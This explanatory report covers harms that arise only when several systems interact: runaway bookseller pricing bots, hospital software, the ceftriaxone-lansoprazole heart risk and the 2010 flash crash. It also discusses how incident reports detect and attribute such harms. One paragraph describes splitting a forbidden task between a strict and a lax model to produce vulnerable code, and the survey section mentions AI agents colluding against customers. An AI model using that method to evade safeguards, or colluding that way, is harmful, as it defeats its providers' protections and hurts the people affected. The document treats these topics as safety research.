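# Reporting and attributing harms that arise only when several AI systems interact

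## What an interaction harm is and what incident reports are for

An interaction harm is a harm that occurs, or becomes much more frequent, only when two or more systems that are each acceptable alone operate together. A small example of the mechanism occurred on Amazon in spring 2011, when two booksellers used software to price new copies of *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print book on developmental biology. In *Amazon's $23,698,655.93 book about flies*, the biologist Michael Eisen recounts how a researcher in his laboratory trying to buy a copy found used ones from $35.54 and two new ones from $1,730,045.91.

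Eisen worked out the two pricing rules by repeatedly checking the prices. Once a day, the first seller's software set its price at 0.9983 times the rival's. Some hours later, the rival's software set its price at 1.270589 times the first seller's. Each round therefore multiplied both prices by 0.9983 × 1.270589, or about 1.268. Ten rounds raise the more expensive copy from about $2.2 million, its price when the laboratory first saw it, to its peak of $23,698,655.93 on 18 April. The next day the first seller's price dropped to $106.23, presumably because someone had noticed, and the rival's followed to $134.97. From there, the same rules would take 51 rounds, or about seven weeks, to reach the peak again.

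Each rule makes commercial sense. Eisen supposes the first seller wanted to be slightly cheaper than anyone else. The second probably did not own the book, relied on its better customer ratings to attract a buyer, and needed a markup to cover buying a copy elsewhere. If the competitor's price is fixed, either rule adjusts its own price once and then stops. Prices keep climbing only when each rule reacts to the other and the product of the two multipliers is above 1.

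Both programs lacked a price ceiling and so were arguably defective from the start, but testing either one against fixed prices would never have exposed the defect. "Acceptable alone" therefore means only that a system passes whatever standard applies to it on its own. Nobody seems to have paid millions for the book, so the episode was a near miss, an event that could have caused harm but did not.

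### What falls outside the definition

Suppose a blood analyser misreads samples and five other hospital programs act on the wrong values. All six systems contribute to the harm, but only the analyser is faulty. Repairing it would end the harm, and testing the analyser on its own would have revealed the fault.

Interaction harms are harder to distinguish from spreading faults when every step in a chain adds a small error. In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) had a language model repeatedly rewrite 100 news articles in different styles. After each rewrite, they tested how many factual questions a language model could still answer from the new version. Correct answers fell from about 96% to under 60% by the eighth rewrite, an average loss of four or five percentage points per rewrite, which an editor might well tolerate once. No single rewrite caused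 the overall loss, so the case is closer to an interaction harm than to a spreading fault.

Many copies of one system can also fail in the same way. Hammond and colleagues expect a small number of underlying models to power most AI agents (systems that pursue a goal over many steps by using tools, software or messages), so the agents would share flaws and biases. If a thousand firms screen job applicants with the same biased model, the total harm is large, but each copy would do its share even if the other 999 were switched off. The harm depends on interaction when the copies affect one another. For example, trading programs that follow the same signal may all sell at once, and each sale lowers the price for the rest. Hammond and colleagues raise this possibility in connection with the US stock market crash of 6 May 2010.

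Deliberate misuse of several tools is the hardest of these to distinguish from an interaction harm by numbers alone. Hammond and colleagues describe an experiment by Jones and others in which a user splits a forbidden task between a capable model with strict safeguards and a weaker model with looser ones. When the task was to produce vulnerable computer code, single models succeeded less than 3% of the time and the combination 43% of the time. That jump is as steep as in any interaction harm, and the company behind each model sees only an innocent-looking part of the task. But somebody planned the misuse, so the search for a cause can end with that person. Interaction harms can occur without anyone planning them, as happened with the sellers of the fly book.

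### The interaction contrast

The interaction contrast measures whether two systems do more harm together than the sum of their separate effects. It is the harm rate with both systems, minus the rates with each alone, plus the rate with neither. A value above zero means that the combination does more harm than the sum. The term comes from epidemiology, where Hu, Lin and colleagues (2024) define it the same way in *Identification of an additive interaction using parameter regularization and model selection*.

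In an invented hospital example, Company A sells triage software, which ranks arriving patients by urgency, and Company B sells software that allocates beds. A regulator has approved each product under a limit of 6 dangerous delays per 1,000 patients.

| Software in use (invented figures) | Dangerous delays per 1,000 patients |
|---|---|
| Neither | 2 |
| A alone | 3 |
| B alone | 5 |
| Both | 12 |

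The contrast is 12 − 3 − 5 + 2 = 6. A adds 1 delay to the background rate of 2, and B adds 3, so adding these separate effects gives an expected 6 delays with both products installed. The hospital gets 12, which is twice the limit, though each product alone stays within it.

The cause might be two ordinary design choices, neither of them foolish by itself. Perhaps A gives doubtful cases a low rank and relies on nurses to recheck them in the waiting room, while B moves low-ranked patients to a distant ward where nobody rechecks them.

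With the same figures, hospitals can easily misplace the blame. Managers will suspect whichever product they installed second, because delays rise from 3 to 12 when a hospital adds B to A and from 5 to 12 when it adds A to B. Each company can truthfully answer that its product meets the limit.

The contrast works by adding and subtracting, and the choice matters. *A Tutorial on Interaction* (2014) illustrates this with data on lung cancer. Per 1,000 people, the risk was 1.1 for non-smokers without exposure to asbestos, 6.7 with asbestos alone, 9.5 with smoking alone and 45 with both. The contrast is 29.9, a large excess. In ratios the picture reverses: smoking multiplied the risk by 8.6 and asbestos by 6.1, which would give a factor of about 53 for the two together, and the actual factor was 41. The tutorial favours the additive measure for public health decisions because it counts people.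 Removing asbestos from the homes of smokers first would save more lives, and an analyst who looked only at the ratios would conclude the opposite. For regulators who set limits in delays or deaths per thousand, the additive scale is the natural one too. (The hospital figures show an excess on either scale.)

An interaction harm requires more than a positive contrast. Smoking and asbestos have a positive contrast, but they don't qualify because neither is acceptable alone. A pair of products can also be unsafe when the contrast is zero. For example, if the four hospital rates had been 2, 5, 5 and 8, each product would have passed its test, but the pair would have exceeded the limit. Approving products one at a time misses this case too, although here the separate effects simply add up.

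*Measuring additive interaction using odds ratios* cautions that a statistical interaction is limited evidence of a causal one. Hospitals that buy both products may be more crowded, for example, and crowding could itself cause delays. Dangerous delays are also rare, which makes the estimate noisy. With 1,000 patients in each of the four groups, the standard error of the contrast (its typical chance variation) would be about 4.7, so a true value of 6 would hardly stand out. With 10,000 in each group, the standard error would fall to about 1.5. Somebody has to pool records from many hospitals, because one hospital will seldom have that many patients, and a hospital that runs both products all year has none of the other three groups for comparison.

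### What incident reports are for

An incident report is a structured account of a harmful or nearly harmful event, sent to an authority or a shared database. One purpose of these reports is to pool information. The European Commission's draft guidance on reporting serious incidents under the EU's AI Act (2025) puts first the aim of giving authorities early warning of harmful patterns. It also names accountability, timely correction and transparency. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) puts more weight on learning, since reports help investigators find causes and prevent a recurrence.

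Interaction harms make incident reports less useful for early warning, learning and accountability. Early warning depends on a signal, a statistical pattern in reports that suggests a possible causal link and warrants investigation. Hospital staff report delays one at a time, and each looks like an ordinary busy night. The pattern appears only if the reports also record which other software was running, and a form with a single box for "the system involved" has no room for that. An engineer who then examines A, the triage software, by itself will find that it works as approved and won't learn how the harm arose. Hammond and colleagues expect accountability to become diffuse when several systems contribute to a decision, much as bystanders in a crowd each leave an emergency to someone else.

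Detection, attribution and reporting are separate tasks that come between the harm and any remedy. Detection is noticing that a harm, or a pattern of harm, exists. Attribution is establishing which systems, and which people or companies behind them, contributed to it. Attribution is distinct from deciding who is at fault, since investigators could show that A and B both contributed to the delays and still find that neither company did anything wrong. The duty to report is a legal obligation on a named party to notify an authority of an event within a set time.

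The fly book case was discovered by chance, because a customer who wanted the obscure title happened to work for Eisen, who found the price funny enough to track. Attribution then took only days, because both prices were public and both multipliers stayed constant. There was probably no authority that either seller had to notify, and the case is still known because Eisen blogged about it.

In the hospital every step is harder. Companies A and B are providers, the companies that develop a system and put it on the market, and each sees at best the records of its own product. The hospital is the deployer, the organisation that uses the systems in its own work. Only the hospital can see both at once, but it may have neither the statistics nor the legal duty. Sidhu and colleagues describe the same problem for AI in general, where signs of an incident may be spread across partner companies, cloud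 providers and downstream developers, and no single actor sees them all.

Automated monitoring misses many incidents. Sidhu and colleagues cite an analysis of incidents in generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of the cases. Monitors probably miss a larger share of harms that fall between two companies, since each of those services had a company overseeing it, though nobody seems to have measured this. Sidhu and colleagues also find no widely adopted system for collecting near misses with AI, so a modern counterpart of the fly book might go officially unrecorded. Legal definitions of an incident also differ, and some exclude near misses.

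### How groups of AI agents go wrong

Hammond and colleagues, with the backing of the Cooperative AI Foundation, wrote the broadest survey so far of what can go wrong between AI systems. They sort failures by the agents' objectives and by whether people want the agents to cooperate.

Miscoordination is failure among agents that share a goal. In the survey's demonstration, two language models acted as drivers, one trained on American rules for making way for an ambulance (pull to the right) and the other on Indian rules (pull to the left). They blocked the ambulance in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for models without this training. Each convention is safe among drivers who share it. The experiment would have been stronger if it had also tested a pair of American-trained models, which would have supplied the missing "acceptable alone" measurement.

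Conflict is the failure of agents with different goals to reach an outcome that would have left some of them better off and none worse off. The survey describes a test by Piatti and others in which language models shared fishing grounds, pastures and the right to pollute. Even the most advanced of them kept the shared resource from collapsing only 54% of the time.

Collusion is cooperation that people do not want, typically between competitors at the expense of customers. The survey's main example is pricing software at German petrol stations. A footnote to the same discussion cites the fly book, which is a slightly odd example of collusion because neither seller could gain from a price that no one would pay. The survey cites it again under feedback loops, where it fits better.

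Behind these failures Hammond and colleagues see seven risk factors, which overlap and which they do not regard as a complete list:

- Information asymmetries: some agents know things that others do not, which invites deception and failed bargains.
- Network effects: a small change in a few agents, or in who is connected to whom, alters the behaviour of the whole group.
- Selection pressures: training and customer choice can favour agents with bad habits, such as aggression towards rivals.
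- Destabilising dynamics: systems that adapt to each other enter feedback loops, as the two booksellers' programs did.
- Commitment and trust: agents that cannot make believable promises lose mutual gains, and agents that can may use the ability for threats.
- Emergent agency: a group shows goals or abilities that none of its members has.
- Multi-agent security: large numbers of connected agents offer attackers new methods and new targets.

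Tests of single systems are a poor guide to interaction harms. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026), which compares 40 safety tests, says that some multi-agent risks are absent when agents operate individually, and that single-agent evaluations cannot predict the dynamics between agents.

Many of the best-documented interaction harms involve medicines or algorithms far simpler than current AI agents. These cases are still informative because the definition and the four rates don't depend on how capable the systems are, and investigators can often reconstruct exactly what happened when the parts are simple. Medicine and finance also have long experience of reporting to authorities, which shows where reports worked and where they failed. Hammond and colleagues recommend drawing on the regulation of financial markets.

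The older cases probably make attribution look easier than it will be with AI agents. A tablet's chemistry stays the same from year to year, and the booksellers' multipliers stayed the same while Eisen watched them. An AI agent, however, may adapt to the agents it meets, and its provider may replace the underlying model, so four rates measured in March may no longer hold in June.

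## Two medicines that are dangerous together: ceftriaxone and lansoprazole

Ceftriaxone is an antibiotic that hospitals use mostly for pneumonia and urinary infections. Lansoprazole reduces stomach acid. Many older patients already take lansoprazole when they arrive in hospital with an infection, so doctors often give both. In 2016 researchers at Columbia University found signs that the pair disturbs the heart's rhythm, although neither medicine was known to do so.

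The disturbance is in the QT interval, the time on an electrocardiogram (ECG) from the start of the heart's main contraction to the end of its electrical recovery. Doctors correct this interval for heart rate and call the result QTc. Lorberbaum, Sampson and colleagues (2016), in *An Integrative Data Science Pipeline to Identify Novel Drug Interactions*, give a normal QTc range of 350 to 440 milliseconds. Above 500 milliseconds, there is a significant risk of torsades de pointes, a fast heart rhythm that can cause sudden death. Most medicines that lengthen the interval do so by blocking the hERG channel, through which potassium leaves heart cells after each beat.

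Drug developers check new medicines for this effect, which drove the allergy medicine terfenadine off the market in 1997 and the reflux medicine cisapride in 2000. But nobody routinely tests combinations of medicines that aren't known to cause it individually, as NEJM Journal Watch pointed out in its summary of the Columbia work. There are too many combinations to test them all. A sample of recent US safety reports included 4,668 different drugs, which form almost 10.9 million pairs (Lopez, Boccia and Sessa, 2026, *Multi-Agent Retrieval-Augmented Causality Assessment (MARCA) of Individual Case Safety Reports in Pharmacovigilance*).

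### From 1.8 million reports to one pair

Lorberbaum and colleagues started with 1,851,171 reports that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had received between early 2004 and early 2009. Few of these mention a long QT interval, which only an ECG can show, so the researchers looked for indirect signs. They trained a statistical model to distinguish 23 medicines known to cause torsades from 530 with no known link to it, using the side effects in their reports. The model kept 13 of 11,305 kinds of event and gave the most weight to the term "drug interaction". Some of the 13 were obvious, such as arrhythmia, but others, such as agitation and suicide, may only reflect the psychiatric patients who take several of the 23 medicines.

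The researchers then looked for the same pattern in reports that mention two medicines. They dropped every pair in which either medicine was already under suspicion, and 889 pairs remained.

Next they searched Columbia's hospital records for patients who had received both prescriptions in a pair within seven days and an ECG within 36 days of the second. They compared these patients with others on only one of the two medicines, whichever had the longer typical QTc by itself. For 251 of the pairs, the records showed no patient who had taken both medicines. Eight pairs remained after a check for the influence of other prescriptions. One was ceftriaxone with lansoprazole. The median QTc was 458 milliseconds in 934 men on both, compared with 446 in 5,734 men on ceftriaxone alone.

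The group tested this pair further in *Coupling Data Mining and Laboratory Experiments to Discover Drug Interactions* (2016), which drew on 1.6 million ECGs from 380,000 patients. Patients on both medicines were 1.4 times as likely to have a QTc above 500. In the laboratory, the two medicines together blocked the current through hERG channels at concentrations that occur in patients. As a negative control, the group tested lansoprazole with cefuroxime, a close relative of ceftriaxone that had raised no suspicion in the reports. That pair had no significant effect on the ECGs or the channel.

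The extra 12 milliseconds don't establish a positive interaction contrast, because the comparison doesn't include men who took neither medicine. If those men had a median of 434 and each medicine added 12, the pair would reach 458 by addition alone. The cefuroxime result doesn't establish one either, since adding a harmless medicine to lansoprazole would leave lansoprazole's own effect unchanged. *A Cautionary Tale of Combination Ceftriaxone and Lansoprazole* (2025), a commentary for children's doctors, describes the proposed mechanism as an additive blockade. The pair could still endanger patients if the contrast were zero, because the two medicines' separate effects would add up.

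According to Columbia University Irving Medical Center's *Dangerous Drug Interactions Uncovered with Data Science*, Dan Roden of Vanderbilt University wrote in an editorial in the same journal issue that the findings were too inconclusive for doctors to tell patients to avoid taking the two drugs together, even patients already at risk of a long QT interval. Roden suggested a small clinical trial.

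### Arrhythmia and death in Ontario

The next large study, seven years later, also used hospital records, but it counted cardiac arrests and deaths instead of measuring millisecond changes on electrocardiograms. In *Ceftriaxone and the Risk of Ventricular Arrhythmia, Cardiac Arrest, and Death*, Bai, Wilkinson and colleagues (2023) followed 31,152 patients in 13 Ontario hospitals from 2015 to 2021. All of them received ceftriaxone with a proton pump inhibitor, the class of acid reducers that includes lansoprazole.

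| Outcome in hospital | Lansoprazole (3,747 patients) | Another proton pump inhibitor (27,405 patients) | Difference after adjustment (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ventricular arrhythmia or cardiac arrest | 3.4% | 1.2% | 1.7 points (1.1 to 2.3) |
| Death from any cause | 19.9% | 10.1% | 7.4 points (6.1 to 8.8) |

If the adjusted figure is right, one in 59 patients taking both medicines has an arrhythmia or cardiac arrest that they would not have had with another acid reducer. That is a large effect for two such common medicines, and there are reasons to doubt that it is so large.

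The lansoprazole patients were sicker to begin with. Before treatment, 9.3% of them had been in intensive care, against 1.9% of the others, and 15.3% came from long-term care homes, against 5.8%. Bai and colleagues weighted the two groups to match on these and many other recorded characteristics. But weighting can't correct for unrecorded differences, and the deaths suggest there were some. About three quarters of the patients with an arrhythmia or cardiac arrest died, so an extra 1.7 percentage points of such events explains roughly 1.3 points of extra deaths and leaves another 6 points unexplained. Bai and colleagues concede that unmeasured differences may account for part of the gap. Frailty is an obvious candidate, since frail patients die more often and may also have more cardiac arrests.

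Bai and colleagues reply that, by their calculation, a hidden difference could explain away the result for arrhythmia and arrest only if it were associated with both lansoprazole and the outcome by a risk ratio of at least 3.7, which they consider unlikely. For deaths, the risk ratio would have to be at least 2.6. The calculation is less reassuring than it might be, because hidden differences probably do explain much of the excess deaths.

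The outcome is also only indirect evidence of the suspected mechanism. Of the 445 events, 412 were cardiac arrests, which have many causes, and only 33 were recorded ventricular arrhythmias. The study had no ECGs and no exact times for the events. It also had no patients taking lansoprazole without ceftriaxone, so it can't show whether lansoprazole alone would have done the same harm.

Other evidence is mixed. *Unexpected Sudden Deaths Following the Co-administration of Ceftriaxone and Lansoprazole* (Harada, Nakanishi and colleagues, 2024) cites a study of a large Japanese hospital database that also found more arrhythmias and cardiac arrests with the pair. The clearest contrary result comes from a 2020 experiment with 26 isolated rabbit hearts. In one group, the experimenters first infused lansoprazole, which left the QT interval unchanged, and then added ceftriaxone, which shortened it.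 Arrhythmias did not increase. A rabbit heart observed during an experiment is a poor model of an 80-year-old with pneumonia, but it has all the heart's ion channels working together, whereas the Columbia laboratory studied only one.

*Real-world evaluation of ceftriaxone-related safety events*, published in December 2025, did not test ceftriaxone with lansoprazole, because the ceftriaxone patients on an acid reducer were taking pantoprazole. Emergencies after ceftriaxone were about as rare as after related antibiotics, and QTc did not differ significantly, which supports the safety of ceftriaxone without lansoprazole. A longer QT interval doesn't always lead to torsades. Ji and colleagues (2025) found in US reports that some combinations of QT-prolonging medicines do not result in torsades, even when one of them is high-risk.

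The interaction is probably real, but its size is very uncertain. Doctors can act despite this uncertainty because another acid reducer will usually work. Bai and colleagues recommend switching to one until there is more evidence.

### How a report describes two medicines

The discovery began with spontaneous reports, which doctors, patients and manufacturers send when they suspect that a medicine caused harm. In the US, manufacturers must by law forward serious reports, while doctors mostly report by choice. Under an international format, ICH E2B(R3), an electronic report lists the patient's details, the events, and every medicine with its dose, dates and reason for use. (ICH is the council through which regulators and drug companies agree on technical rules.)

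Each medicine also gets a role. "Suspect" means the reporter thinks the medicine may have caused the event. "Concomitant" means the patient was taking the medicine but the reporter does not suspect it. "Interacting" means the reporter suspects an interaction with another medicine, which should carry the same label. A fourth role covers medicines the patient never received, for instance after a prescription error. The US database also separates the primary suspect from secondary suspects.

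The format therefore lets reporters record interaction harms, but they seldom do. Suppose a patient who has taken lansoprazole for years has a cardiac arrest on the third day of ceftriaxone. A doctor who suspects a medicine at all will probably mark the new antibiotic as suspect and the familiar acid reducer as concomitant. To mark both as interacting, the doctor would already have to know about the interaction that the reports are supposed to reveal.

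The commentary for children's doctors found no published case of heart trouble in a child on both medicines. It adds that doctors would probably not have recognised one, because they had no evidence from children to alert them to the risk. Children do receive the combination. At one US children's hospital, 335 of 230,212 admissions over ten years involved both medicines, or about three a month.

A report that gets the medicines' roles wrong is still useful if it lists both medicines and the analyst includes both. Lorberbaum and colleagues counted medicines whether they were listed as suspect, interacting or concomitant. Researchers who study one medicine often exclude combinations instead. *Steroid-Induced Thrombosis*, an analysis of US reports from 2004 to 2024, excluded cases that involved combination therapy to isolate the effect of each drug. That is sensible for its purpose, but it also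 removes any evidence of an interaction.

### Detecting a pair with Omega

Reporters rarely name interactions, so analysts have to infer them from counts of reports. *A statistical methodology for drug–drug interaction surveillance* (Norén, Sundberg and colleagues, 2007; published in a journal in 2008) presents a measure for this called Omega. It compares the number of reports that mention two medicines and an event with the number expected if the medicines did not interact.

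To study two medicines, A and B, and an event such as cardiac arrest, an analyst sorts all reports into four groups and counts how many in each group mention the event.

| Medicines in the report (invented figures) | Share of reports that mention the event |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0.1% |
| A without B | 0.3% |
| B without A | 0.3% |
| Both (1,000 reports) | 2.0%, or 20 reports |

A adds 0.2 points to the background of 0.1%, and so does B. Without an interaction, 0.5% of the reports with both medicines should mention the event, which makes 5 reports out of 1,000. The actual number is 20. (The full method adds odds instead of shares, which makes almost no difference for rare events. It also treats a medicine whose share lies below the background as adding nothing.)

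Omega is then the base-2 logarithm of the ratio between the two numbers, after the addition of a half to each:

Omega = log2((observed + 0.5) / (expected + 0.5)) = log2(20.5 / 5.5) ≈ 1.9

A value of 0 means that the count is as expected, and each unit above 0 means a doubling. Chance alone could produce a positive value, so the analyst also calculates a lower limit. The method describes uncertainty about the true ratio with a gamma distribution, a standard curve for quantities that can't be negative, here with shape 20.5 and rate 5.5. 2.29 is the ratio below which 2.5% of the distribution lies, so the lower limit is its base-2 logarithm, about 1.2. The pair counts as a signal because this limit is above 0.

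The added halves matter when numbers are tiny. With one observed report and 0.01 expected, the raw ratio is 100. But Omega is only about 1.6, and its lower limit is about −2.2, so there is no signal. Without the added halves, a database with millions of possible pairs would produce very many alarms based on a single patient each.

Omega uses the same four groups as the interaction contrast, but uses shares of reports instead of rates among patients. In the example, the contrast in shares is 2.0 − 0.3 − 0.3 + 0.1 = 1.5 percentage points, which corresponds to the 15 reports above expectation.

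An analyst could also calculate the expected number by multiplication. Each medicine triples the background share, so the two together would raise it ninefold, to 0.9%, and the expected number would be 9 reports. With 20 observed, the pair would still be a signal. With 12 observed, it would be a signal against the additive expectation of 5, where the lower limit is about 0.25, but not against the multiplicative expectation of 9, where the lower limit is about −0.5. The multiplicative baseline is higher whenever both medicines raise the share of the event on their own, so some pairs that are signals under the additive baseline are not signals under the multiplicative one.

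Thakrar, Grundschober and Doessegger (2007), in *Detecting signals of drug–drug interactions in a spontaneous reports database*, tried both assumptions on four known interactions, including one between methotrexate and diclofenac that harms the bone marrow. According to the literature that Lorberbaum and colleagues review, additive baselines tend to perform better. Lorberbaum and colleagues' 13-event fingerprint outperformed the additive method of Norén and colleagues at identifying pairs that contain a known QT risk. That advantage may not carry over to other harms, because the fingerprint depends on a reliable list of single medicines that cause the harm.

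### Attribution in one patient

A signal does not show whether the pair harmed a particular patient. To judge this for a single medicine, assessors commonly use the Naranjo scale, which dates from 1981. Its ten questions include whether the event began after the first dose, whether it eased when the patient stopped the medicine, and whether anything else could have caused it. Assessors add up the points and rate the medicine as a doubtful (0 or less), possible (1 to 4), probable (5 to 8) or definite (9 or more) cause.

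The scale works poorly for interactions because it assesses one medicine at a time. When a doctor scores lansoprazole, ceftriaxone counts as an "alternative cause" and lowers the score, and vice versa. A medicine gains a point if the patient recovers after stopping it, so the blame tends to fall on whichever one the doctor stopped first.

One of the deaths that Harada and colleagues describe shows the difficulty. An 81-year-old man on dialysis had been on ceftriaxone for 14 days and also received lansoprazole in the last 24 hours of his life. His QTc interval was already 508 milliseconds on admission, and he was taking trazodone, an antidepressant that can itself lengthen the interval. Staff found him dying half an hour after a stable reading. On the Naranjo scale, ceftriaxone, lansoprazole and trazodone would each probably be rated "possible", and no item on the form would address the combination.

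John Horn, Philip Hansten and Lingtak-Neander Chan published the Drug Interaction Probability Scale in 2007 to fill this gap. It also has ten questions, but they cover both an "object" drug, whose effect changes, and a "precipitant" drug, which changes it. Assessors ask whether the event fits the known properties of each drug and the expected timing. The most useful question is whether the event went away when the patient stopped the precipitant and continued the object drug unchanged. If it did, the object drug alone is a poor explanation. A score below 2 means an interaction is doubtful, 2 to 4 possible, 5 to 8 probable, and more than 8 highly probable.

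The questions on this scale are the right ones for the man on dialysis, but few of them can be answered. His case gains a point for earlier reports of the interaction and loses it for the other plausible causes. Nobody could stop one medicine and see whether he recovered, and he had no ECG between admission and the arrest. A strict assessor would score the case at about 0 and a generous one at perhaps 3, so the rating could be doubtful or possible. Harada and colleagues found three such patients among 146 sudden deaths over ten years at one hospital, and don't claim that the combination killed them.

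Bai and colleagues mention a better-documented patient whose QTc rose by 58 milliseconds between ECGs taken before and after a doctor added lansoprazole to ceftriaxone. The timing and the measurement would both earn points, and a fall in QTc after stopping lansoprazole alone would have earned another. The labels still fit awkwardly, because the molecular mechanism is unclear and either medicine might be changing the other's effect.

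### Weaknesses of reports, and some remedies

Most harms are never reported. If staff are equally likely to forget to report a harm whatever the patient was taking, the ratios stay the same but become less precise. *On the assessment of adverse drug reactions from spontaneous reporting systems*, by van der Heijden, van Puijenbroek and colleagues, shows that certain kinds of under-reporting don't distort comparisons between medicines. Selective reporting does distort them. After publicity about a dangerous pair, doctors may report cardiac arrests on that pair more readily than other cardiac arrests, and the signal then grows even though the danger hasn't changed.

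Duplicate reports are a particular risk for interactions, because a doctor may notify the makers of both medicines and each maker may forward the case. Suppose the 20 reports in the Omega example described only 10 patients, each reported twice. The correct Omega would be about 0.9 with a lower limit just below 0, and the signal would disappear. Analysts routinely remove reports that share an identifier, but two companies' reports on one patient will usually have different identifiers, so analysts have to compare ages, dates and events to find them.

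Illness also biases the results. Very sick people take many medicines and have more cardiac arrests, so pairs that are common in intensive care look dangerous. Lecture slides from the Uppsala Monitoring Centre, which manages the World Health Organization's database of such reports, recommend separate analyses by age, region and period. They also warn of masking, in which a large number of reports about one product raises an event's background share of reports and hides weaker signals about other products.

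Reports don't count the people who took the medicines safely, so the share of reports that mention a given harm doesn't measure the risk of that harm. The share that mention cardiac arrest might be high for some pair of medicines only because patients taking them rarely report anything milder. Hospital records include the patients who had no problems, which is the main reason the Columbia group used them next.

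That step also removed most of the false signals. Only 8 of the 889 flagged pairs passed. Some of the others were presumably false alarms, but 251 pairs had no patients at Columbia and so went untested, and many more had too few patients for a fair test. A second hospital system could have tested some of them, which is why Lorberbaum and colleagues proposed repeating the analysis elsewhere.

### Surveillance in 2025 and 2026

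The US database received more than two million reports in 2025, nearly three times as many as in 2011, according to Lopez and colleagues. In August 2025 the FDA began publishing new reports daily instead of quarterly. Analysts can now see a cluster sooner, but daily publication doesn't correct reports that omit the second medicine or list it in the wrong role.

Researchers have turned to automation because of the volume. Lopez and colleagues built a group of four AI agents that search the literature, read drug labels, classify the evidence and reason about the case. A human assessor then used the agents' output to fill in the Naranjo scale. They tested this system on 215 US reports, which contain 1,562 drug-event pairs, about seven per report. The final verdict matched that of human experts for 79.4% of the pairs.

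Of the three questions identified as hardest, the one about alternative causes had the weakest agreement beyond chance (Cohen's kappa was 0.27, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). On this question, a second medicine counts against the first as the cause. Even perfect agreement would not solve the older problem, because each combination still contains only one drug. A similar system could apply the Drug Interaction Probability Scale to pairs, but this would require many more assessments, since a report that lists seven medicines contains 21 pairs.

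### Where the comparison with AI fails

The evidence in this case depends on medicines staying the same. The Columbia group could take a suspicion raised by reports from 2004 to 2009 and test it in hospital patients and on heart channels because ceftriaxone is the same molecule in all three. Bai and colleagues could pool seven years of admissions, during which the risks stayed similar from year to year. Medicines also have standard codes for their ingredients, so an analyst can group brands that contain the same ingredient.

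AI systems are not stable in this way. Bürger, Besouw and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing Trustworthy AI in Healthcare Through Meta-Research*, stress that clinical practice and patients change around a medical AI device even after it is approved. The device may also change, because its provider replaces the model or because a deployer alters its instructions or connects it to new tools.

Suppose the 20 reports in the Omega example were about two AI products, and updates to both had spread the reports evenly over ten combinations of versions. Each combination would have 2 reports against 0.5 expected. Omega would be about 1.3 with a lower limit of about −1.3, so none of the ten would count as a signal. An analyst who pooled the versions would detect the signal again, but could be mixing a dangerous combination with nine harmless ones. Analysts could choose between pooling the combinations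 and analyzing them separately only if reports recorded the version and settings of both systems.

AI systems are easier to investigate than medicines in one respect, because engineers can rerun both systems on the original inputs, whereas doctors can't repeat the treatment of a patient who has died. A rerun is possible only if both providers kept the exact versions and someone kept an audit trail, a time-ordered record of actions from which events can be reconstructed. Since an AI system's output can vary from run to run, the engineers would repeat the test many times with both systems, with each alone and with neither. This would give them all four rates, which the Ontario study could not provide because all its patients received ceftriaxone.

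## The stock market crash of 6 May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, US share prices fell by about 5% in five minutes and recovered over the next ten, in what is now known as the flash crash. Anyone watching a screen could see it happen, but the authorities took almost five months to attribute it, and people still dispute their findings. Unlike the drugs ceftriaxone and lansoprazole, the systems involved were computer programs that reacted to one another within seconds.

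The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) investigated the crash together. The SEC oversees the trading of US shares, and the CFTC oversees futures, which are contracts to trade something at a set price on a later date. The CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events* (2010) dates the agencies' preliminary findings to 18 May and their final joint report to 30 September.

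### A sale that followed volume

The fall began in the E-mini, a futures contract whose value follows the S&P 500 index of large US companies. Investors had been nervous all day because of bad economic news from Europe. At 2:32 p.m. in New York, the fund manager Waddell & Reed started a program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against a fall in the shares it held. According to the joint report, the program was set to sell 9% of the volume traded in the previous minute, regardless of price or time. The sale took about 20 minutes. An earlier sale of the same size by the firm had taken more than five hours, using human traders and several programs that took account of price and time as well as volume.

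Many of the first buyers were high-frequency traders, firms that use computers to trade within fractions of a second and try to hold very little at any moment. They bought some of the contracts, reached their holding limits, and began to sell, often to one another.

| Time in New York | What happened, according to the joint report |
|---|---|
| 2:32 | The sale of 75,000 contracts begins. |
| 2:41 to 2:44 | High-frequency traders sell about 2,000 contracts net, but trade nearly 140,000. The E-mini falls by about 3%. |
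| 2:45:13 to 2:45:27 | High-frequency traders trade over 27,000 contracts and end up with only about 200 more than before. The E-mini falls by another 1.7%. |
| 2:45:28 | An automatic safeguard at the futures exchange stops E-mini trading for five seconds. |
| 2:45:33 | Trading resumes, and the price soon begins to recover. |
| 2:51 | The sale of 75,000 contracts ends in a rising market. |

In the 14 seconds before the pause, high-frequency traders traded about 135 contracts for each one they added to their holdings. Volume was high even though almost nobody wanted to keep what they bought, so a program that used volume to measure demand would have greatly overestimated how much the market could absorb.

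The feedback loop works in four steps:

1. The program sells some contracts to high-frequency traders.
2. These traders pass the contracts among themselves, so each one adds to the volume several times.
3. The program measures the higher volume and sells more in the next minute.
4. The new contracts go round in the same way, and the price falls because few of the buyers intend to keep them.

An example with invented numbers shows when the loop becomes dangerous. Suppose that other people trade 10,000 contracts a minute independently of the program, and that each contract the program sells changes hands *k* times within the minute, counting the first sale. If the program sells *S* contracts in one minute, total volume is 10,000 + *kS*, and in the next minute it sells 9% of that, or 900 + 0.09*kS*. Its sales settle at about 990 a minute if each contract changes hands once, about 1,640 if each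 changes hands five times, and 9,000 if each changes hands ten times. Above about 11 times, 0.09*k* is greater than 1 and sales keep growing. The two booksellers' pricing rules had crossed the same threshold. Even below it, selling at several times the intended pace can be enough to disrupt a market like the E-mini when buyers are scarce.

*Market Participants and the May 6 Flash Crash*, by the SEC's Gregg Berman (2010), reports that the number of contracts people had offered to buy, at any price, fell from about 100,000 at the start of the day to below 50,000 by mid-afternoon and 15,000 at 2:40. About four minutes later it was about 1,000. Offers close to the current price had looked stable for most of the day, so traders who watched only those would have missed the decline.

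### From futures to individual shares

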